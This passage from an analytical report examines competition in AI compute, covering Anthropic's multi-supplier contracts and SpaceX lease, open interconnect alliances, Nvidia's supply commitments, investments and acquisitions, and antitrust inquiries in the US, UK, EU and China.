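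SpaceXAI and the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda account for about four-fifths of the Nvidia capacity in the table. Without companies like these, Anthropic might have had to rely even more on Google's and Amazon's chips. This partly explains why Nvidia is willing to help finance neoclouds.

Anthropic has been unusually open about its motives. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, reports its warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, suppliers and distributors while also developing rival models, so their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic has written software that distributes its work among four makers' chips, partly to depend less on any one of them. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* explains that Anthropic is also starting to lease chips directly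 and to pay other companies for data centres' land, power and daily operation. It doesn't need a competitor's cloud business for that capacity, though Google still designs many of the chips.

Anthropic would have reason to sign with many suppliers even if it did not fear them, because customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute it could get, according to the filing. Its plan to lease chips directly is better evidence of a response to concentrated control, because Anthropic gives dependence on its competitors as the reason.

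Anthropic buys computing power from several suppliers but cannot switch freely between them, because it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses their machines. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. If its growth disappoints, the contract with SpaceXAI would be the easiest to end. Ending it would reduce Anthropic's use of Nvidia's chips but leave its commitments to Google and Amazon in place.

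### Renting from a competitor

SpaceXAI rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic even though its Grok model competes directly with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic needed capacity sooner than Amazon and Google could deliver it, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). Colossus 1 was already running, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

SpaceX, which owns Colossus 1, had capacity to spare because it was moving its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled to connect Colossus 1 with its other data centres because of delays in the links and mismatched chips. Its AI business was also losing a great deal of money. SpaceX became a large cloud supplier mainly because it had machines it could not use well, and there is little sign that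 it set out to challenge the hyperscalers.

The lease gives a competitor power over Anthropic's supply. NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Musk described it as a 180-day agreement that either side could then end with 90 days' notice. Ninety days is far too short to build a replacement. The article also reports Musk saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term and would give Anthropic a reasonable way out, but that "we might need it back at some point".

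The companies have since enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared their filings and found that the rent had risen from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion at full delivery. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. This gives Anthropic a few more months' security, but the agreements could still end by early April and the end of May, respectively.

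SpaceX would also suffer if the lease ended. Its AI business reportedly earned about $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's rent at full delivery would come to more than 11 times as much each quarter. SpaceX would probably find other customers in a shortage, but perhaps not at once or on the same terms. The rent gives SpaceX a strong reason to keep supplying a competitor unless it badly needs the chips for its own models.

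### Alliances for open standards

A buyer can mix several makers' chips more easily if they all use the same connections and software. The thousands of chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly. Nvidia's chips use NVLink connections within a cabinet. Many data centres connect their cabinets with InfiniBand, a type of network that Nvidia has dominated since it bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020.

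AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced UALink in May 2024 as an alternative to NVLink that any chip designer could use. Amazon, Apple and Alibaba later joined them. The group published its first specification in April 2025, for connecting up to 1,024 chips. Many of the same companies had founded the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in 2023 to adapt Ethernet, the standard technology for office and internet networks, as a substitute for InfiniBand. The consortium published its first specification in June 2025.

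Ultra Ethernet has made more progress in the market. AMD and Broadcom have introduced network cards designed for it, and data centres already had many suppliers of Ethernet equipment. But Nvidia has also joined the consortium and sells large amounts of its own Ethernet equipment, so Ultra Ethernet could replace InfiniBand without taking much business from Nvidia.

UALink would threaten Nvidia more directly, but UALink equipment has been slower to arrive. AMD designed Helios before switches built specifically for UALink were ready, so Helios sends UALink's messages over Ethernet switches made with Broadcom's chips. Helios does use another open design, for a wide cabinet, which Meta developed and shared through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre designs. Any manufacturer may use the design, though Meta is a large AMD customer and had its own reasons for wanting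 AMD to adopt it.

The members of an alliance like UALink benefit if customers can swap one maker's chips for another's, but each would prefer its own products to be hard to replace. Broadcom sells Ethernet switches, so a separate UALink network could reduce its sales. In 2025 it promoted its own version of Ethernet for the same job. Google already has its own way of connecting TPUs, so it needs UALink much less than AMD does.

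Nvidia made leaving UALink more attractive in May 2025, when it began to let other companies connect their chips through NVLink, provided the finished system also included Nvidia's products. Intel agreed that September to make processors that use NVLink, and in December Amazon announced that its next Trainium chip would support it. Both companies are members of UALink and can keep supporting its open standard, but they now have less reason to spend money on making it succeed quickly.

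Shared software has a similar problem. PyTorch already runs on several makers' chips, and OpenAI publishes a programming language called Triton that can produce fast code for Nvidia and AMD chips. But the fastest programs often still have to be tuned by hand for each chip. The companies that would gain most from solving this are also the most able to do it alone. Anthropic, for example, has its own software for four kinds of chip and little reason to give it to smaller competitors.

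AI coding tools could make it easier for everyone to leave CUDA. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in July 2026 that Claude had set up AMD's servers by itself over a weekend, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*. He was speaking at an AMD event, a day after AMD had promised to invest in Anthropic. Getting a server to work is also easier than getting the best performance from it. If such tools can eventually do both, a small company could leave CUDA without waiting for an alliance to agree on a replacement.

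## How do dominant firms deal with entrants?

Nvidia and the large cloud companies have responded to new competitors with long-term supply contracts, investments, licences and faster product releases. All of these can keep a rival weak, but a well-run company might do the same things if it had no rivals. The terms of the deals are often the best evidence of whether a company is trying to weaken its rivals, and Nvidia has had to disclose many of them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

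### Reserving memory and packaging

An advance purchase contract settles how much a supplier will deliver in later years. The buyer can then plan chips it has not yet launched, and the supplier can borrow and build with less risk. Other buyers may suffer because a memory plant takes years to build. Suppose memory makers can produce 100 units next year and Nvidia normally takes 50. If Nvidia reserves 60, the other chip designers have to share 40 instead of 50. But if Nvidia's contract persuades the memory makers to expand to 120 units, the others can have 60. The effect on rivals depends on how much new capacity the contract brings, and how soon.

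Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) says they are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. The table shows when the purchases fall due, using that filing and figures from Tom's Hardware for the next quarter.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Committed by late July 2026 | Committed by late October 2026 |
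|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 (to January 2028) | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Nvidia's orders from suppliers for fiscal 2028 more than doubled in three months, to $203 billion. That is about what it needs to meet its own forecasts. It expects revenue to grow by about 75 per cent that year, to roughly $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent, which implies production costs of $200 billion to $208 billion. The comparison is rough, because production costs also include items such as warranties, and parts bought in one year may go into chips sold in the next. Still, a company buying memory just to keep it from AMD or Google would probably order more than it could use, and Nvidia does not seem to have done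 that.

Rivals can lose out even if Nvidia uses every part it orders. *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September that customers had already contracted for more than 75 per cent of the next year's output. Nvidia is only one of those customers, but a start-up with a chip ready for 2027 would have to compete for the rest with every other company that had not ordered early.

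Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that tight memory supply came from the same demand that was driving Nvidia's growth, and that the company was working with all three memory makers to increase capacity, according to CIO Dive. But Nvidia expects the shortage to last until the end of fiscal 2028, so by its own forecast it will be more than a year before the new contracts bring in enough memory for everyone.

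Nvidia is paying for expansion more directly in other parts of the supply chain. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers of packaging, chip testing, optical parts and substrates (the small boards on which chips sit). The extra capacity will arrive from 2027 through 2028. In November Nvidia announced more partners, and Kress indicated that it might pay suppliers in advance to speed up their expansion. Nvidia says it aims to match capacity to demand (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, a copy of Nvidia's press release).

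If Nvidia pays for a production line that nobody would otherwise have built, reserving the output takes nothing away from its rivals, unless the supplier would have used the same equipment and engineers to serve them. Two of the companies, Amkor and SPIL, do advanced packaging, so these deals might even weaken TSMC's control of that step. Other chip designers would benefit only if Nvidia left them some of the capacity.

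Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of its supply agreements before it places a firm order, though it may have to pay for the change. This lets it reserve capacity it may not use, while its rivals have to plan as if that capacity were gone. The same flexibility makes the commitments a weaker deterrent in Dixit's sense, because a company that can cancel parts has less need to cut prices to use them up.

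### Lending its credit to customers

Sites with enough electricity are also scarce, and Nvidia has begun to help customers secure them. The largest case is the Ohio data-centre campus that will serve OpenAI. Nvidia has agreed to cover some of OpenAI's lease and power payments, up to $105 billion in total, if OpenAI defaults. In exchange, the owner, SB Energy, will install only Nvidia's AI systems there, with limited exceptions. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts, more than twice OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

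Nvidia has an ordinary commercial reason to ask for exclusivity, since it would be unlikely to risk $105 billion to help a customer install AMD's chips. The guarantees end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, which suggests that they are meant to make up for OpenAI's weak credit. Without Nvidia's backing, SB Energy might have built less or charged more. In return, Nvidia takes on the risk of having to take over a lease or find a new tenant, although ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that it has not yet paid anything under its guarantees.

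A smaller chip company could lose such a site even if its chip were better or cheaper, because it could not offer a guarantee of that size. The OECD thinks competition authorities may need to intervene when exclusivity prevents rivals from reaching customers or getting key inputs. OpenAI still has large orders with AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. The case that this is foreclosure would be stronger if OpenAI cut those orders while the Ohio site went ahead. Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more on the same campus.

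Nvidia supports neoclouds that buy its hardware by promising to rent whatever capacity they cannot sell, typically for six years. A neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more, and Nvidia may then receive a share of the revenue. Lenders can be more confident that the machines will earn something, so the neocloud can borrow and grow. Nvidia does not mention exclusivity when describing these agreements, but a neocloud that preferred AMD's chips would need a similar promise from someone else. This gives Nvidia an advantage unrelated to the quality of its chips.

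### Licences, stakes and acquisitions

In December 2025 Groq, an American start-up that designs inference chips, gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so Groq can still offer the same designs to others. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) reports that Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff were to join Nvidia. Groq was to stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running its cloud service.

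CNBC put the price of Nvidia's licensing agreement with Groq at about $20 billion. According to ITdaily's *Nvidia closes licensing agreement with Groq for 20 billion dollars*, this would be Nvidia's largest transaction ever, but Nvidia denies that it acquired Groq. In its accounts for January 2026, Nvidia still owed $3.9 billion for the licence, listed as "accrued purchase consideration". It paid $2.9 billion of this over the next six months.

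A company may be able to absorb a rival's team with less scrutiny than if it bought the rival outright. The OECD describes how Microsoft hired key staff from the AI developer Inflection and licensed its technology. The British competition authority treated the arrangement as a merger and cleared it, while the German authority found that it fell below the national thresholds for review.

On the harshest reading, the Groq deal was a killer acquisition, meaning the purchase of a young company to remove a future threat. In the clearest cases, the buyer shuts the product down. Nvidia instead says it will use Groq's technology to speed up inference, so customers may still benefit, though they would have to buy it from Nvidia. It is unclear how strong a competitor Groq would have become on its own. If it was heading the same way as Graphcore, the deal did the market little harm.

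Nvidia has also become a very large investor. In July 2026 it held $99 billion of stakes in other companies, including gains in their value, and had committed to invest $25 billion more. It spent $42 billion on shares in six months, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. Nvidia says the investments are meant to help its business partners grow and to strengthen its own competitive position. Its holdings gained nearly $24 billion in those six months, so the investments might have looked attractive even if they had led to no chip sales.

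Nvidia won business from two rival chip designers by investing in Anthropic, but it didn't win exclusivity. Anthropic had relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest in the company and announced that Anthropic would run on Nvidia systems for the first time, starting with one gigawatt. Anthropic later ordered more chips from both Google and Amazon and signed a contract with AMD. The investment gave Anthropic a third large source of chips and probably made it less dependent on Google and Amazon.

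Intel, once the dominant maker of computer processors, has tried for years to sell its own AI chips. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop several generations of products with it. Nvidia's customers need processors that work well alongside its AI chips, and much existing software relies on Intel's processors. Intel also needed the money. But Intel now earns more when Nvidia's systems sell, so it has less reason to spend heavily on a competing AI chip.

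Nvidia's decision to open NVLink has a similar effect, because a customer that designs its own chip can use it and still buy part of the system from Nvidia. Amazon plans to use NVLink with its next Trainium chip and remains a very large Nvidia customer. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that Amazon would install another two million Nvidia chips by mid-2028.

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face doesn't make chips, but its users decide which chips to run those models on. A few days earlier Nvidia had warned investors that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers ran them mainly on competitors' chips. Owning the site would give Nvidia some influence over that choice, for instance by making models easier to use on its own hardware.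 Nvidia has promised to keep the site open. Outsiders could check this by testing whether models on Hugging Face continue to work as well, and as soon after release, on AMD's chips and Google's TPUs.

### A new chip every year

Nvidia used to release a new data-centre design about every two years and now aims for one a year, so a rival's chip can be out of date before it is ready. If a company had set out to match the H100 and finished when Blackwell launched, its chip would have had two-fifths of Blackwell's peak speed. If each chip cost $15,000 to make, the company would have had to spend $37,500 to match the output of one Blackwell, compared with $30,000 to buy the merchant chip in the illustrative figures used for the entry threshold.

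A newcomer therefore has to aim well ahead of today's best chip, guess how fast Nvidia will improve, and pay for its next design before the current one has earned much. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, more than AMD's entire data-centre revenue in roughly the same months. Some of that money goes to games, cars and software, so the comparison slightly overstates Nvidia's advantage.

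Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Hyperscalers had it working in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. That gives competitors less time to sell to customers who are waiting for Nvidia's new chips to work properly.

Releasing better products quickly is the easiest of these methods to defend, because competition is supposed to reward it and customers gain even if rivals fail. It also burdens Nvidia, which admits that the scale and complexity of its systems have caused production delays. Speed would look more suspicious if it depended on denying rivals the means to keep up. Rivals need memory and packaging at the right time for each generation, so if Nvidia's advance orders delayed a rival's chip by a year, the rival could miss a whole generation.

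### Cloud companies and AI developers

AI developers are among the cloud companies' largest customers, and they also compete with the cloud companies' own models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In its January 2025 staff report, it put the three cloud companies' total investment at more than $20 billion. Microsoft's $13 billion in OpenAI made up most of that, according to heise online's *Microsoft, Google*.

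The staff found that developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer has to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's computers. If providing that service costs $1.5 billion, the investor has paid only $2.5 billion for $4 billion of shares. It can get the same result by paying partly in computing credits instead of cash. The developer gets compute that it might not have been able to buy otherwise, but it builds its software around one company's machines, and moving later takes time and money.

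The cloud companies also received varying degrees of consultation, control and exclusivity rights, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025), an Investing.com article. FTC staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch and for other companies to get compute and skilled engineers. They also noted that the investors could see technical and business information that nobody else had. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned in the agency's press release of lock-in and of start-ups losing access to key inputs.

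In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part and stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

The partnerships have changed a good deal since then.

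| Partnership | Early arrangement | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, and has agreed to use Amazon's chips from 2027 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon was Anthropic's main training partner | Anthropic also uses Microsoft's cloud and several neoclouds, but has committed to up to five gigawatts of Trainium |
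| Google and Anthropic | Google was an investor and cloud supplier | Google's chips account for about half of the value of Anthropic's main contracts |

Exclusivity has loosened most. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, in effect trading a larger order for more freedom to choose suppliers. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Nvidia reported in early 2026 that Anthropic was expanding its use of Microsoft's cloud, so the three largest cloud companies now all supply it.

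Spending commitments, however, have become much larger. If Anthropic's growth slowed, the minimum payments it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft could tie it to its investors almost as firmly as an exclusivity clause. These payments matter less while demand exceeds supply, because Anthropic would use the capacity anyway. The staff's concern about sensitive information also remains relevant, since Anthropic still rents from companies that develop competing models.

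The FTC also saw a risk that the cloud companies would eventually take over the developers, heise online reported. So far that has not happened. Anthropic has filed to list its shares, and both developers are preparing their own chips.

### When does a partner remain a competitor?

A company that accepts money or a licence from a stronger one is most likely to remain a competitor if it keeps the people who make its product and has another source for what its partner supplies. Anthropic and OpenAI meet both conditions reasonably well. Several powerful companies have tried to form closer ties with each of them, which partly limits the influence any one of them gains. OpenAI has a guarantee from Nvidia, warrants from AMD and a long contract with Microsoft, so it can still threaten to move some of its work.

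Groq is in a weaker position. Its non-exclusive licence leaves it free to sell its designs, but many of the people best able to improve them now work for Nvidia. Such a licence protects competition only if the company that granted it can still develop the technology or find another buyer.

Each company's later conduct should show whether its partnership has ended the rivalry.

| Company | Partner | Evidence that it still competes |
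|---|---|---|
| Groq | Nvidia | It releases a new chip under its new management, or licenses its designs to another chip maker |
| Intel | Nvidia | It sells its own AI chip to large data centres, or supports UALink in its products |
| Amazon | Nvidia | Trainium supplies a growing share of Amazon's new computing power |
| OpenAI | Nvidia, Microsoft | It installs AMD's chips and its own in the quantities it has promised |
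| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | It moves work away from an investor that offers worse terms |

Amazon has the strongest record so far. It has delivered large numbers of Trainium chips and plans to sell them to other companies. But it is also buying more from Nvidia, and it doesn't publish Trainium's share of its new computing power.

A company might also have changed course without any deal. Intel, for example, could give up on AI chips because customers don't want them. Blaming Nvidia's investment would require evidence, ideally from Intel's internal documents, that Intel had a promising chip and dropped it after taking the money. When a large firm acquires a small one, the OECD recommends that authorities examine the buyer's internal documents, which may reveal whether its managers saw the smaller company as a threat.

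## Have competition authorities limited control of compute?

Customers who depend on a dominant supplier can also complain to a competition authority. Authorities have made it somewhat easier to change cloud company, and their objections helped stop one very large chip merger. But in late 2025, OECD researchers found no completed enforcement action in AI infrastructure. The main cases against Nvidia and the cloud companies were still open a year later.

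### What an authority can and cannot do

A competition authority can block a merger, ban a practice, or order a company to give others access and make it easier for customers to leave. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. British, American and European authorities worried that Nvidia could restrict its rivals' access to those designs, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022.

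A dominant seller's conduct is harder to judge than a merger. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates in return for their loyalty, which the Commission said shut out AMD. Suppose a customer needs 100 chips at $30,000 each and has to buy at least 80 from the dominant seller because its software runs on nothing else. The seller offers 10 per cent off everything if the customer buys all 100, which brings the total to $2.7 million. Eighty chips at full price cost $2.4 million, so a rival can charge at most $300,000 for the other 20, or $15,000 each, half the dominant seller's full price.

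The EU's highest court finally threw out the finding on rebates in 2024, stressing that the Commission had to examine such schemes thoroughly and answer Intel's economic arguments.

A large market share is not illegal in itself. Under EU case law, a firm with more than half of a market is presumed dominant, and Nvidia has more than half whether or not Google's TPUs count as competing chips. A competition authority still has to show that Nvidia abused its position.

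Competition authorities cannot create a supplier. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines, but neither has a working extreme ultraviolet system, and a ruling against ASML would not give them one. Authorities can, however, act against foreign companies that sell in their territory. Between 1998 and 2002, the main makers of ordinary computer memory, including Samsung, Hynix and Micron, fixed prices. American prosecutors later collected $300 million in fines from Samsung and $185 million from Hynix, and some Samsung executives went to prison. Samsung, Hynix and Micron now make all the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips.

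### The OECD's advice

The OECD wrote its 2025 paper for competition officials from its mostly rich member countries. It attributes concentration partly to how expensive and slow it is to enter the market, since individual chipmaking tools can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and new chip plants take years to build. The paper accepts that high profits can be a fair reward for innovation, at least at first.

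Customers who want to switch face other costs. Studies by several national authorities found that cloud companies charged customers to move their data out, and that some software cost more on a rival's cloud. Japan's authority expected Nvidia to keep its lead in training AI models but thought it might face more competition in running them. It also warned that customers might stay with Nvidia even if another chip were as good.

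Firms that work in several layers can use their strength in one to gain an advantage in another, for example by selling two products only as a package. Courts sometimes accept a technical reason for selling products together. In the 1970s IBM defeated a claim that it had illegally tied memory to its processors, because the court thought the combined product was better. Nvidia could make a similar argument for selling complete cabinets of servers.

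The OECD wants authorities to act against abuses, study compute markets early, and argue for public computing centres and open-source technology. It also suggests judging a firm's position by its future orders, because last year's sales go out of date quickly.

Merger rules can miss deals like Nvidia's with Groq. The OECD mentions a similar deal, in which Nvidia spent over $900 million to hire key people from the start-up Enfabrica and license its technology. The European Commission has been less able to examine small deals since September 2024, when the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities cannot send it a merger that they have no power to review themselves. Several countries have responded to such gaps by letting their authorities review deals below the usual thresholds.

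The OECD is more cautious about forcing chip companies to supply everyone on fair terms, as some telephone companies must. Officials would have to decide on a fair price for a product that took billions of dollars of research to develop.

### Cloud services in Britain and the European Union

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent a year studying cloud services and in October 2023 passed the case to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). According to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*, Ofcom was concerned about the fees for moving data to a competitor and the work needed to make programs run on another cloud. In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. It recommended investigating whether to give both companies "strategic market status", which lets the CMA set rules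 for a company without showing that the company broke the law.

The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to prioritise those investigations. According to *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, the board pointed to changes the two companies had announced. The changes were voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* describes them as non-binding.

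The companies have done much of what they announced. In October 2026 the CMA reported that both had removed the fees for customers who leave, cut those for customers who use several clouds, and begun connecting their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's. It still saw barriers to switching, and in November it asked developers about two of them: the systems that control who can log in to a cloud, and Kubernetes, a program that manages software across many machines (CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026)).

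These changes should help small customers more than frontier developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from several companies. A small firm that stores its data with Amazon can now move to a neocloud without paying an exit fee. If it leaves the data with Amazon and rents only AI chips elsewhere, it may still pay a reduced fee each time it moves data out. There is no sign yet that the changes have reduced Amazon's or Microsoft's market share.

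A separate CMA case may matter more. The authority has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, and plans to examine whether Microsoft's licences discourage customers from running it on other companies' clouds. It has to decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)).

In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. Neither meets the law's numerical thresholds, but in June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both are gatekeepers anyway. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) says that customers appear locked in and that the companies'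 AI tools and partnerships now strongly influence which cloud provider customers choose.

Amazon has about 30 per cent of the European cloud market and Microsoft 25, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Neither reaches the share at which EU courts presume dominance, so the Digital Markets Act is easier to use against them than ordinary antitrust law. At the end of November 2026, the final decision on applying the act to their cloud units was still weeks away (CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*). The companies would then have six months to comply, so the law is unlikely to change how they treat customers before mid-2027. The Commission is also examining whether the act's duties suit cloud services.

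### Inquiries into Nvidia

The press first reported in 2024 that the US Justice Department was investigating Nvidia after competitors complained. Investigators were reportedly asking whether Nvidia gave better prices and earlier deliveries to customers who bought its complete systems. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the inquiry was still under way in October 2026 and that the department was also reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. In November, hours after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, the news site Semafor reported an antitrust investigation of the company but didn't say what it covered (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*). This may be the same inquiry.

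There is little sign that the American inquiry has changed how Nvidia sells. Even its 2025 offer to open NVLink required the use of Nvidia products.

The French competition authority raided premises while investigating the AI chip sector, and said in a 2024 report that its investigators were watching the sector closely. The authority had not completed a case by late 2025. The OECD's list of inquiries into Nvidia includes none by the European Commission, which has dealt with the company mainly through merger reviews.

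One of those mergers was Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, whose network equipment connects the chips in a data centre. The Commission approved it without conditions in December 2019, reasoning that even if Nvidia used Mellanox's products to disadvantage other chip makers, this would affect only a small part of the market. Mellanox's technology is now central to Nvidia's data-centre business. Nvidia might have come to dominate AI chips without Mellanox, but the case shows how hard it is to predict a merger's effects in a market that is about to change.

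China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia avait besoin du feu vert de Pékin pour racheter Mellanox* reports that the public conditions require Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on fair and equal terms and keep its products compatible with competitors' hardware. Nvidia has been able to ask the regulator to remove the conditions since April 2026, but they remain in force until it agrees.

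The Chinese regulator opened an antitrust case in December 2024, and nine months later it preliminarily concluded that Nvidia had broken both Chinese competition law and the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox. Nvidia says the findings concern its compliance with American export controls, which oblige it to sell weaker chips in China. If so, Nvidia cannot satisfy the Chinese regulator without breaking American law. The regulator has not published its final decision. If Nvidia's Chinese sales fall, it would be hard to tell whether the case was responsible, because the export controls also reduce them.

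### Does intervention come too late?

Competition cases usually last much longer than the year that Nvidia now aims to take between chips.

| Case | Began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's rebates (EU) | fine in 2009 | court annulled the finding in 2024 |
| Cloud services (UK) | October 2023, after a year's study | voluntary changes since March 2026 |
| Nvidia's sales practices (US) | by 2024 | no public charges |
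| Nvidia and Mellanox (China) | December 2024 | preliminary finding only |
| Cloud services (EU) | November 2025 | final decision pending |

Such delays make punishing past conduct much less effective. A rival that loses its customers to an illegal rebate may leave the market long before a court confirms the fine. But merger control acts before a deal closes, and it stopped the takeover of Arm within about two years.

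The threat of an order can also produce results sooner than an order. Amazon and Microsoft changed their fees while the CMA could still have opened a full investigation. In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Kip Meek, who had chaired the British inquiry, called the voluntary approach sensible, partly because it reduced the risk of unintended consequences. But the companies could reverse these voluntary changes if the threat faded, so the CMA is keeping a full investigation under review and will report again in spring 2027.

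### Could regulation protect Nvidia?

Other critics worry that intervention will weaken the large companies best able to challenge Nvidia. Hagiu and Wright (2025), whom the OECD cites, argue that each large AI company wants the layers of the industry it does not control to be cheap and competitive. They think at least seven companies could end up working in several or all layers, and that early intervention may be unnecessary. Amazon's Trainium chips fit this argument, since Amazon rents out computing power and gains from cheaper chips.

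The cloud cases so far pose little danger to Trainium. Exit fees make it expensive for Microsoft's customers to try Amazon's chips, so removing the fees could lead Amazon to gain business as well as lose some. Fines under the Digital Markets Act have also been small for companies of this size. The largest total, €890 million for Google, is about a twentieth of what Amazon expected higher component prices to add to its 2026 spending.

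The act's limits on companies favouring their own products could matter more if the Commission used them to stop Amazon steering cloud customers towards its Trainium chips. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reports that the limits would apply to both companies, but it is unclear whether they would cover the choice of chip.

Microsoft objects that regulators are ignoring Google's growing cloud business. Google has only about 14 per cent of the world cloud market but owns more AI compute than anyone else, so rules based on cloud revenue could leave it with the fewest duties in this market.

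### Antitrust at the most concentrated layers

The authorities' most advanced work concerns cloud services, one of the least concentrated layers. The Arm case and the price-fixing convictions show that antitrust can also reach chip design and memory. The focus on cloud has led to the claim that antitrust cannot reach the layers with the highest concentration scores, which are chip design, memory, packaging and lithography, but this is too strong for the first two. The OECD expects collusion to be more likely when products become interchangeable, but high-bandwidth memory is currently less standardised than ordinary memory, and a shortage can explain its high prices without a cartel.

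ASML, a Dutch company, is also subject to EU competition law. It has bought suppliers of light sources and of technology for detecting errors in light beams, and owns 24.9 per cent of a Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts. An authority could examine deals like these, or act if ASML refused without good reason to sell to a chip maker. But ASML would still be the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines.

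A competition authority could reduce concentration among AI chip designers by ordering TSMC to change how it allocates packaging capacity. If TSMC had 100 packaging slots and gave Nvidia 60, the authority might require it to offer ten of those to other designers. Nvidia's share of new AI chips would then fall, although TSMC's share of packaging would stay at 90 per cent. The authority would first need evidence that TSMC had treated the other designers unfairly, since Nvidia may have more slots because it ordered earlier. Taiwan's government would be best placed to enforce such an order, but it would risk upsetting TSMC's largest customers.

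## When do states build their own compute, and when do they side with a leader?

Competition authorities cannot create a supplier, but governments can pay for new capacity. Since 2023 the European Union, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Gulf states have started or enlarged sovereign compute programmes. Most of them buy chips designed in the United States, and some rely on American companies to run the data centres. A state seeking more control over its compute can therefore end up working more closely with the country it depends on.

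### How dependence becomes leverage

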